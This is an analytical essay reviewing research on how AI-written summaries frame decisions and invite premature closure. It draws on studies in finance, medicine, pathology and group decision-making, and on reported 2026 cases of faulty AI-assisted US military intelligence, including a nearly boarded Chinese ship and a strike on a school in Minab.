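Research on investors provides the best case for summaries with a strong frame. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) had ChatGPT summarize companies' reports to investors. Positive documents became more positive when summarized, and negative ones more negative. By Alessa and colleagues' reasoning, this shift in tone looks like a distortion, but the summaries explained the stock market's reactions better than the full documents did, perhaps because the important news in the originals was hard to find among routine text.

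Investors may also make better decisions with summaries. MIT News reports research in which investors who used GPT-4o to summarize companies' earnings calls earned higher returns than those who didn't. The summaries were more technical for experienced investors and simpler for novices. A crisis team could also tailor summaries for its engineers and press officers, but people who read different versions might then understand the event differently.

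*Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures* describes a field experiment with online investor calls in which summaries of company reports served as "focal points" for questions to managers. Less experienced investors asked a larger share of the questions, and managers gave longer and more detailed answers. In a crisis, a summary could help someone new to the incident ask useful questions. But if it focuses on the supplier's update, the questions probably will too, and the team will learn more about the supplier's explanation than about any other.

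LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* describes how Cho, Huang, Pacelli and Rennekamp (2026) studied AI summaries of financial news in two ways. They took 1,734 *Wall Street Journal* articles about 158 companies and compared stock trading and returns after articles with an AI summary, about a third of the total, and articles without one. Unless the newspaper chose which articles to summarize at random, a difference in trading could come from the stories themselves. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which business students read randomly assigned articles with or without a summary and then tried to recall them. The experiment can isolate a summary's effect on memory, but it can't show whether readers judged the news well, since someone may remember a summary's main point and still misunderstand the event.

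### Whether crisis staff would react the same way

These studies suggest that framing would affect crisis staff too, but they are a poor guide to how much. Shoppers, news readers and students had little at stake and usually no expertise in the subject. The investors had money at stake, but their task was different, because a share price soon shows whether other people read the news the same way. None of the experiments compared accurate summaries that suggested different causes for the same event, which would be the closest test of whether framing leads to premature closure.

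Expertise should weaken the effect. An experienced hospital engineer knows how often updates cause failures and how often the timing is coincidental, while a shopper who has never used a headlamp can rely only on the review. But expertise is narrow, and senior decision-makers often work outside their own field. Khatiwada and colleagues cite earlier research in which framing changed the policy preferences of politicians, who presumably knew more about policy than most voters. How much their preferences changed depended on the strength of the frame, what they already believed and whether they also saw a competing frame.

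Accountability could weaken or strengthen the effect of a summary's framing. A manager who may have to defend a decision at an inquiry has a reason to check the original reports, but may also prefer whatever action is easiest to defend. An official summary that points to one cause makes some actions easier to defend than others. At Stockwell, accountability may have made officers reluctant to rule out a bomber.

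Time pressure probably strengthens the effect, because a reader in a hurry may read only the headline and first sentence, where framing matters most. Lack of access to the sources should strengthen it too. A *Wall Street Journal* reader who doubts a summary can read the article it comes with, but a minister with a one-page brief is more like the shoppers who saw only an AI summary.

Abeer Alessa, who led the shopping study, told UC San Diego that the impact "could be much more extreme" when the stakes are high. Her examples in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* are summaries of healthcare documents and of students' admissions profiles. But her experiment did not vary the stakes, and high stakes also give people a reason to check what they read. For an ordinary, accurate summary, the effect size of 0.14 from the history experiment is a more realistic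 starting point than the 32-point difference in purchases.

Even a small effect on individuals can matter if a whole team reads the same summary. Suppose that nine people have to choose between two actions and each is equally likely to favor either one. If a summary shifts their opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, each person's probability $p$ of favoring the action it supports rises from 50 to about 56 percent. If they vote without influencing each other, the probability that at least five of the nine favor it is

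$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k} \approx 0.64.$$

The effect on the team's decision, 14 percentage points, is more than twice the effect on each member. If the nine had read separate summaries that leaned in different directions, much of the effect would cancel out. Real teams talk before they decide, and a member who has read the original reports may correct the others. But if all nine have read only the summary, they may take their agreement as a sign that the summary is right, just as the smokejumpers at Mann Gulch were reassured by their colleagues' calm.

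## When the AI account arrives before people form their own

An AI summary can affect people differently depending on whether they read it before seeing any of the evidence or after forming a view. Research on this is indirect, because it comes mostly from medicine and laboratory groups rather than from organizations in a crisis.

### How an early explanation takes hold

For an invented example, suppose that calls to a city's emergency number start to fail in two districts at 7 a.m. Builders have just cut a cable nearby. Overnight, the telephone company also changed the software that routes the calls. At 7:10 the duty manager, who hasn't read any of the messages yet, gets an AI summary that blames the cable. It could mislead her in three ways:

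- It directs her search. She sends a crew to inspect the cable. The crew will find out how bad the damage is, but nothing about the software.
- It colors later facts. At 7:30 calls fail in a third district, which the cable doesn't serve. She assumes that the builders have cut a second cable.
- It keeps other explanations from coming up. She never asks what else changed overnight, so nobody tests the software.

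A missing explanation is the hardest problem to notice, because the manager can't return to an explanation she never thought of the way she can to one she has rejected.

The order of the facts shouldn't matter, because multiplying the ratios, as in the outbreak calculation, gives the same product in any order. If two people start from the same odds and receive the same facts in a different order but reach different conclusions, at least one has given some fact the wrong weight. Researchers can use this to tell bias from a reasonable reaction to misleading evidence.

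A summary also differs from a new fact because it is a conclusion drawn from messages the manager may read later. If she believes the summary and then treats those messages as confirmation, she counts the same evidence twice.

### Premature closure in medical diagnosis

Doctors have long studied premature closure. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors, 90 of which had injured the patient, 33 fatally. Faults in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74 percent of the cases. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and lack of knowledge was uncommon.

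Like the case studies of disasters, this sample leaves out doctors who settled on a diagnosis early and were right, so it can't show how often doctors settle too early. Reviewers who already know the correct diagnosis may also easily see which alternatives the doctor should have considered. A study of simulated emergencies, *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, includes successes as well as errors. Doctors in their internship year found the correct diagnosis in 57 of 67 sessions. Those who anchored on an early impression took longer to find it and were more likely to settle on a diagnosis too soon.

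*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes a case that shows how an early label can outlast the evidence for it. A 44-year-old man went to the hospital with a headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and after a biopsy his doctors made a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. They gave him steroids and other drugs, and he felt better. Over the following months, his doctors came to see the diagnosis as certain, and his records came to present it that way, although repeated scans showed the masses growing. A second biopsy four months later found an aggressive brain tumor.

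Steroids also relieve the swelling around a tumor, so his improvement did not settle the diagnosis. The growing masses were better evidence, but that evidence came after the diagnosis. Newman-Toker adds that the pathologist's doubts never properly reached the doctors who treated him. They therefore anchored on an early diagnosis without knowing how uncertain it was, as readers of an AI summary might.

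### An experiment on early and late clues

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure directly by measuring reading time. They asked 58 medical students in the United Arab Emirates to diagnose 12 written cases. Some cases included, at either the start or the end, a true but distracting detail that pointed to the wrong disease. In one, a man with liver cirrhosis had had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which might suggest that the cancer had returned.

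| Distracting detail | Average accuracy | Diagnoses that followed the detail | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 |
| At the start | 11% | 33% | 0.44 |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.46 |

The students read about 11 percent faster with the detail at the start than without it. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure. If the students had been weighing two diagnoses, they should have slowed down.

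Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, doubts that the students were biased at all. The distracting detail gave them one more piece of information, and a rational reader who sees it should consider the other disease more likely. A rational reader would reach the same conclusion whether the detail came first or last, so an effect of order would suggest bias, but the experiment provides only weak evidence of one. Accuracy was 11 percent for the early version and 17 percent for the late version, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reading time for the late version fell halfway between the other two, so the claim that only an early detail speeds people up rests on a small difference.

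The instructions may also have encouraged students to settle on an answer early, because they told students to work quickly and said that "the first impression is often correct". So the experiment clearly shows that misleading information does harm, but only suggests that it does more harm when it comes first.

Al Essa and colleagues think the underlying problem is a lack of knowledge. They cite their earlier work, in which such details did not mislead doctors who knew which findings distinguish similar diseases. This explanation fits poorly with the 2005 review, which rarely found a lack of knowledge, though reviewers can easily miss gaps in a doctor's knowledge. If the explanation is right, specialists dealing with a familiar kind of failure have some protection from a bad early summary, and executives dealing with an unfamiliar one have little.

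### Summaries and recommendations in trauma care

The closest comparison of a summary with a recommendation under time pressure comes from pediatric trauma care. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US health systems and analyzed the decisions of 34. Each participant watched 12 simulated cases based on real injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice read the ambulance crew's report, the vital signs and the examination findings in about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 seconds to answer.

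In three cases they had no AI support. In three others, a display listed the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. The researchers call this AI information synthesis. In the remaining six, the display also showed risk levels and recommendations once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The table shows how often the final answers were correct, depending on when participants settled on them.

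| Support | Settled during the spoken report | Settled afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Synthesis | 55% | 65% |
| Synthesis and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Overall accuracy for each kind of support lies between the two figures in its row. Accuracy was low because the researchers had chosen borderline cases. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with synthesis and recommendations as with no support, a statistically significant difference. With synthesis alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment found no significant difference between the two kinds of AI support, so it doesn't establish that adding recommendations works better than synthesis alone.

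In about half of the 816 decisions, participants gave a first answer after the ambulance report and vital signs but before the examination findings. They changed their first answer in only 11 percent of decisions. Neither kind of AI support changed when these experts answered, which is evidence against the simplest version of the concern about AI summaries, that they make people commit earlier.

The recommendations usually arrived after participants had an answer, so the experiment also shows what happens when people form their own view first. Participants corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers they had reached before seeing a correct recommendation, and abandoned 2 of the 31 correct answers they had reached before seeing a wrong one. Their first answers protected them from most of the bad advice but also kept them from using most of the good advice.

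The recommendations may not explain all of the improvement in results. Answers that participants settled during the spoken report were correct more often in the cases with recommendations (64 percent) than in those with synthesis alone (55 percent), although no recommendation had appeared yet. Some of this gap arises because a participant who later corrected a wrong answer moved from the first column to the second. The rest may be chance, or the prospect of a recommendation may have made participants more careful.

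The synthesis in this experiment was an accurate list of findings with no explanation. A typical incident summary that names a likely cause falls between such a list and a recommendation, and it may get less scrutiny than a recommendation. Several participants worried about relying too much on the recommendations, but few had concerns about the synthesis, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". Another resident warned that it could emphasize the wrong information. Mastrianni and colleagues did not test a misleading synthesis, so we don't know how many of these experts would have noticed one.

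### Anchoring and automation bias in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again, with an AI estimate on the screen from the start. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

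The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right without AI followed a wrong AI estimate and got the answer wrong. In 29 assessments, a correct AI estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. The difference between 38 and 29 could be due to chance.

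The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong when working alone. Among experts who had been right and then saw a wrong estimate, the share who changed to a wrong answer must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI, and some experts would have crossed the 25 percent line on a second look anyway, so the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals or all 29 corrections.

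To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far each expert moved from the first estimate toward the AI's. If $I$ is the expert's estimate alone, $A$ the AI's estimate and $F$ the final one, then a final estimate between the two follows

$$F = (1-w)\,I + w\,A,$$

where $w$ is the weight on the AI's advice. The average weight was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. Suppose that an expert had estimated 20 percent alone and the AI's estimate is 40 percent. At the average weights, the final estimate would be about 30 percent without time pressure and 31 percent with it. Both cross the 25 percent line.

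Reversals occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without time pressure, but time pressure made the resulting errors larger. The final estimates in these cases missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. With only 19 reversals in each condition, the size of this effect is uncertain. The increase in the weight given to the AI's advice is better established because it draws on nearly all the assessments.

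Giving the AI's estimate half the weight can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good estimates with unrelated errors is usually better than either. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the experts could not fully ignore the AI when it was wrong, although they gave bad estimates less weight than good ones. More experienced experts relied on it less.

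Pathologists who saw an AI estimate from the start moved about halfway toward it, while trauma providers who had already answered rarely changed their answers. This is consistent with order mattering, but the tasks differ too much to prove it, because the pathologists gave percentages, which can shift slightly, and the trauma providers made yes-or-no decisions, which can't.

Mastrianni and colleagues review other experiments that varied the order more directly. In some, people who saw AI advice only after a delay or after making their own decision accepted it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In one experiment with non-experts under time pressure, those who saw the advice first answered faster and were about as accurate. An organization that makes its staff form their own view first may therefore lose time and miss some good advice. Doing so is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong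 often enough or its mistakes are serious enough.

### Facts that only one member knows

Spreading the evidence across a team often doesn't make the team less likely to settle on an explanation too early. Experiments that the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus began in 1985 show why. In these "hidden profile" experiments, each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The group can find the best option only by combining these private facts. Groups usually spend more time on the facts everyone already knows, and many choose the wrong option.

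In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave groups of five people facts about three invented cities competing to host a sporting event. A city's score is its number of good points minus its number of bad ones. On all the facts, Eldoron scores 6 and Myloria 2, but each member received a selection in which Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. If the members had voted on their own information alone, they would all have chosen Myloria.

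The researchers assigned each of 281 groups to work on its own, with a written reminder to share information, with a human facilitator, or with GPT-4o as facilitator. The AI sent a message every 90 seconds, such as one calling on quiet members or keeping track of the pros and cons. It had access only to what the members had told each other.

Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with the AI, compared with 39 percent of the groups without help. Yet only 23 percent of the groups with the AI chose Eldoron, compared with 31 percent of the groups without help, though this difference could be due to chance. Groups with human facilitators did no better than groups with no facilitator.

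The reason appears to be that groups did not use the facts they heard. If they had added up the points that members mentioned, 63 percent of the groups with AI and 60 percent of those without help would have chosen Eldoron. Facts about Myloria, the city everyone had favored at the start, were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron. Some members may have had good reasons to give some facts more weight, so not every choice of Myloria was necessarily a mistake. Still, like the duty manager reacting to the third district, groups heard contrary facts and kept their early favorite.

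A later experiment had a better outcome. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 read the discussion and decided whether to summarize it, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others, and the success rate was the same either way.

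| Experiment | What members' own facts favored | Correct without help | Correct with AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | The same wrong city for everyone | 31% | 23% |
| Córdova and colleagues | A different candidate for each member | 33% | 57% |

Several differences could explain the contrast. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, which also challenged early agreement. They told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Above all, the three members of each group leaned toward different candidates, so one member always started out favoring the best candidate, whereas nobody did in the other experiment.

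If every member of a crisis team reads the same AI summary before the meeting and it points to the wrong cause, the team starts out like the groups that all favored Myloria. Members who first form their own views from different reports are more likely to disagree at the start, and an AI facilitator seems to help most when there is some disagreement. Neither experiment tested this directly, because in both the AI joined only after members had received their own facts.

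The 57 percent may partly reflect more agreement rather than better judgment. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the AI made unanimous votes much more common. In a crisis, a tool that helps people agree could also help them agree on the wrong explanation.

### An argument without an experiment

*Who's Sense is This?* (Cheng and Houben, 2026) argues that a group's understanding of a large body of information usually starts out vague and becomes clearer over time. Earlier research found that people who see someone else's insight during the vague stage may focus on it without checking it properly. Cheng and Houben expect the same with AI, because it works so fast that its interpretation will usually come first. In one of their examples, a criminal investigation, an AI fills gaps in the evidence with assumptions and presents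 the result confidently.

They report no data and conclude with questions. Will an early AI insight dilute or exclude people's own perspectives? How does it affect later decisions if it is wrong, or if it is logically correct but people's preferences matter? How could designers reduce these problems? The pathology experiment bears on the first question, but only for individuals who make numerical estimates. The second matters most for organizations, and answering it would require an experiment with teams.

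They suggest that people might adopt an AI's insight because they prefer algorithmic judgments, come to rely on a convenient tool, or find a humanlike system persuasive. But they also infer from earlier studies that people tend to distrust algorithms when a bad decision would have serious consequences. If so, crisis staff may be less inclined to adopt an AI's account than people planning a holiday.

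### What a shared mistake costs

A simple calculation shows what a team can lose when everyone relies on the same summary. Suppose that five analysts have to choose between two explanations, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} (0.7)^k (0.3)^{5-k} \approx 0.84.$$

If all five team members adopt a summary that is right 70 percent of the time, the team is also right 70 percent of the time, which is no better than one person relying on the same summary.

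The table also includes an intermediate case, in which each analyst has a 50% chance of adopting the summary and otherwise judges independently.

| How the analysts decide | Majority right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84% | 0.2% |
| Half the time from the summary | 75% | 3.5% |
| Always from the summary | 70% | 30% |

The last column may matter more than the loss of accuracy. When independent analysts reach the wrong conclusion as a group, at least one of them almost always disagrees, which gives the manager a reason to look again. The manager gets no such warning when the analysts have all adopted a wrong summary, because they all agree.

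Keeping a few people away from the summary would restore some of that warning. Suppose three analysts adopt it and two work only from the original reports. The three can outvote the two, so the majority is still right only 70 percent of the time. But when the summary is wrong, at least one of the two will disagree with it 91 percent of the time. There will also be false alarms, because at least one of them will disagree 51 percent of the time when the summary is right.

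Real analysts are never fully independent. They read the same news, have similar training and talk to each other, so 84 percent is too optimistic. They also can't read as much as a language model in the time available. If a short deadline reduces each analyst's accuracy to 60 percent, an independent majority is right only 68 percent of the time, slightly less than the shared summary. A summary that is right 90 percent of the time would also be more accurate than the majority of the five analysts in the original example, so the calculation only argues against shared reliance on a mediocre summary.

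### When a shared early summary helps

Independent judgment also fails when each person's share of the evidence is misleading. In the experiment with the three cities, all five members would have chosen Myloria if they had voted independently. Giving everyone a summary of all 30 facts at the start would have removed the hidden profile, because each member could have seen that Eldoron had more in its favor.

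Organizations face this problem on a larger scale. Córdova and colleagues cite the 9/11 Commission, which found that different US agencies each held clues to the 2001 attacks and that resistance to sharing kept anyone from putting them together. People who never see another agency's reports can't bring them up in a meeting, however open-minded the participants are. A shared AI summary could show those facts to people who would never have exchanged them.

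The model needs access to the private facts, which the facilitators in the two experiments did not have and which a security agency may refuse to provide. It also has to keep facts that come from a single source, which models often leave out when asked only to summarize. A summary that repeats what most sources report would reinforce what everyone already knows, just as an ordinary discussion does.

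A summary could also save time that people then use for checking. In the trauma experiment, some participants used the display to review findings that were hard to remember from the spoken report. With synthesis alone, participants were also right more often when they decided after the report than during it. But they chose when to decide, so the cases they took longer over may have differed from the rest.

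People don't necessarily spend the time they save on checking. The medical students who read faster after an early misleading detail could have taken as long as they liked over the rest of the case, but they moved on. In the emergency-call example, a summary that saves the duty manager ten minutes helps if she uses the time to ask what else changed overnight, but if she uses it to send a second crew to the cable, she is only pursuing the wrong explanation faster.

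## AI-written reporting in intelligence analysis

In 2026, news reports described two cases in which the US military acted, or nearly acted, on faulty intelligence that AI had reportedly helped produce. These cases are direct evidence from organizations under pressure, which none of the experiments so far could provide. But the public knows about them mainly through those reports, some of which rely on anonymous officials. Most of what analysts and researchers have written about AI in their profession is argument rather than measurement.

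### From raw reporting to a policymaker

In *AI and expertise*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on another government's meetings, and military planners can't inspect an enemy's missiles, so they leave it to an intelligence service to collect the information and work out what it means.

In a hypothetical case, a country has moved tanks toward its border, and a minister in a neighboring country wants to know whether this is an exercise or preparation for an attack. The table shows how the material reaches the minister.

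| Stage | What people do | Where AI enters | How the exercise could drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Pick out and translate the reports worth reading | Software filters and translates incoming reports | An intercept about hotel bookings for foreign observers doesn't mention tanks, so the filter skips it |
| Open-source summary | Follow the news and social media | A model condenses thousands of posts | Fifty posts repeat one rumor of war |
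| Drafting | Weigh the evidence and write the assessment | A model suggests explanations or writes the text | "Could be an exercise" moves to a background paragraph, then disappears |
| Checking | Compare the draft with its sources | A model looks for unsupported claims | The model checks every sentence in the draft but doesn't look for what is missing |

Finished intelligence is an assessment written for people who will not see the raw reports. US standards require its writers to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from judgment, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. The standards also give words of probability fixed ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. An AI model that swaps one for the other to vary its wording therefore changes the assessment.

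American intelligence agencies adopted generative AI early, but in 2024 they still thought people should treat it like a "crazy, drunk friend", according to Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024). Two years later, their leaders were talking mostly about speed. DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026) reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe argued that no approach to new technology is free of risk and that his agency had to move fast. The CIA has also reorganized its technology and purchasing offices, partly to buy commercial products more quickly, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). Outsiders still can't tell from these accounts who at the agency checks AI-written text.

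Other governments and groups can automate parts of the same work. In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) mentions an Iran-linked user who had Anthropic's Claude models help build software to track US naval forces from public information.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

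The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot to assess information from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misjudged what the ship was carrying. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the usual format of an official report, which went out to military officials.

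CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

CNN had four sources for the episode, but not for every detail. The table is based on passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) and Israel National News' account.

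| Detail | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | 4 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | 2 |
| Military planes were in the air | 2, including one of the two above |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | 1 |
| AI had caused similar errors in the intelligence community before | 1 |

Some of these distinctions disappeared within days. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributed both the boarding party and the planes to all four sources. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* attributed the claim about similar errors to CNN's "sources", in the plural. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the chatbot for misidentifying the cargo, but its one-line description blames the analyst. All of these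 versions come from CNN's reporting, so they are not independent accounts.

### What officials checked, and when

None of these accounts mentions anyone reviewing the report before it went out. The analyst did not notice the error, according to The Maritime Executive, and commanders treated the report as accurate.

The only check in CNN's account came just before the planned operation, when officials CNN does not identify looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material, and the military called off the boarding. The coverage does not explain what made them look, or whether they read the manifest, questioned the analyst or asked another agency. If a rule requires a second look before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late, but the military was lucky if somebody just happened to be suspicious.

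Checking earlier would have done little harm. By the calculation used for the November outages, acting at once makes sense only if the expected loss from being wrong, $(1-p)L$, is smaller than the loss $D$ from waiting. If wrongly boarding a Chinese ship would do 1,000 times as much harm as an hour's delay, commanders would need to be more than 99.9 percent sure of the cargo to justify skipping an hour of checking. Waiting does more harm if the ship is about to reach port, but a single report seldom justifies that much confidence.

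A claim also needs more checking when the thing it describes is rare. Suppose that one cargo ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons. A chatbot recognizes every such ship but also wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. The probability that a flagged ship really carries the parts is

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.09.$$

In this invented example, the chatbot is right about 99.9 percent of innocent ships, yet about ten of every eleven ships it flags are innocent. The real analyst may have asked about this ship because it already looked suspicious, which would make the starting odds higher. A human analyst with the same error rate would raise as many false alarms per ship, but can examine only a few manifests a day, while someone with a chatbot can ask about hundreds.

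### How a chatbot's answer became intelligence

The formatting may have done as much harm as the wrong answer. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A standard report suggests that an analyst has weighed the sources, whereas a reader who sees the same words in a chat window knows where they came from and can decide how far to trust them.

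This goes further than the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described. In their account, a manager who receives a conclusion without the evidence at least knows which specialist drew it and can judge that person's record. Commanders who read the ship report would have assumed that the analyst had drawn the conclusion. The officials who later examined the report had to find out for themselves that a chatbot had drawn it.

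With a label such as "drafted with AI", the report's readers would have known that AI was used, but they might not have been more careful, since readers in Khatiwada and colleagues' experiment did not trust labeled news any less. Attaching a copy of the manifest to the report would probably have helped more, because a commander's staff could have compared the two.

The analyst asked the chatbot a question and it gave a false answer, so the case does not show that summarizing closes off alternatives. An AI summary can make readers settle on one explanation too early without stating anything false, if it omits a rival explanation or a hedge. Investigators would need the chatbot's original reply to find out whether that also happened here. If the reply described the cargo as "possibly" nuclear-related or listed civilian uses, and the formatted report left this out, then AI rewriting helped hide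 the alternatives. If the reply was as definite as the report, the formatting hid only where the claim came from.

Commanders who read the report prepared to act on one explanation before anyone had tested it, an example of premature closure. But a false report written entirely by a person could have had the same effect.

In September, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the reported failures. Such an investigation could settle some of the open questions. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their demand that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could guarantee that, just as none can guarantee reports without human errors. It would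 be easier to enforce a rule that somebody must trace each key claim to its source before a report goes out. Schuler cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

### The school in Minab

The senators also asked about a US strike in February 2026 that hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. They cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note that one of its targets was a school. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

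In the ship case, people believed a false claim that had entered the system, while the reporting on Minab suggests that a vital fact was already in the system but did not stop the strike.

The two errors call for different checks. Anyone who compared the ship report with a correct reading of the manifest could have found the mistake. In Minab, someone who traced the target back to the outdated data would have found that the two agreed, and might have felt reassured. To catch that error, a checker would have had to ask how old the data was and look for anything that contradicted it.

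Minab is closer to the concern about AI summaries, because models are especially likely to leave out a fact that only one source mentions, such as a note about a single building among thousands of targets. But the reporting does not establish that an AI summary left the note out. People may have had it in front of them and not read it, or the targeting staff may never have opened the file it was in. The number of targets could also be to blame. If AI lets a command select targets faster than its staff can read the notes on them, they will miss some notes even if no summary omits any.

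### The case for blaming people

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led an early Pentagon project to use AI on drone footage, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. On this account, the military would have lacked people who could check a target even without AI.

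The Maritime Executive makes a similar point about the ship. Companies that adopt AI stress that the person who delivers the work remains accountable for it. The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer before sending it, and commanders could have asked for a second source.

The United States made very similar mistakes before language models existed, which supports this view. In 1993 it accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a military supply office but used a flawed method to locate it, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not have the embassy's current location. An intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop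 the strike.

These precedents show that such errors can occur without AI, but AI could still make them more frequent or harder to notice. Judging its effect would require comparing the rate of serious errors in reports written with and without AI, and neither the military nor the agencies have published those figures. CNN's source who described earlier AI errors gave no number.

Blaming individuals also doesn't explain why they didn't check. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a military AI strategy, promising to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some of those barriers may be the reviews that would catch a false report. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable and reliable and its staff to use appropriate judgment, but a source familiar with current policy told CNN that there is no real guidance on how a human in the loop will prevent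 civilian deaths. Analysts will probably check a chatbot's work less if they have to work fast and have no set procedure for checking it. If so, a rule that protects time for checking would help more than better training.

### Warnings from inside the profession

In *Judgment Under Tempo*, another essay in the CIA's journal, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, suggests why careful people might check less. Edmondson argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which over time makes it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Nobody intends this effect, and it rarely causes an immediate error.

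Suppose two analysts cover the same crisis. One files a clear explanation within an hour, while the other takes four hours and reports that three explanations remain possible. If the platform puts new and readable items first, more people will see the quick report. Its author gets more questions and perhaps a promotion, and younger analysts notice. After a few years, most reports may give a single explanation, even though nobody told analysts to leave out alternatives.

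Edmondson proposes that analysts choose their posture explicitly. An analyst might decide at the start whether a crisis calls for a quick update or a considered judgment, and label the report accordingly.

This argument is difficult to test because it predicts few visible errors, so the number of scandals in a year would not show whether it is right. Agencies could instead look for the gradual change by comparing reports from before and after the introduction of a new platform. They could count how many reports discuss an alternative explanation, how often they express uncertainty, and how often later events contradict them.

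An essay in the journal's June 2026 issue argues more broadly that generative AI takes part in interpretation, whereas earlier sensors and computers gave analysts more material but left the interpreting to people. Generative AI suggests how to frame a problem and which options to consider before the analyst has reached a conclusion, and it can do so again at every later step. Under time pressure, the essay warns, the analyst may only accept or reject the AI's suggestions instead of developing new ideas.

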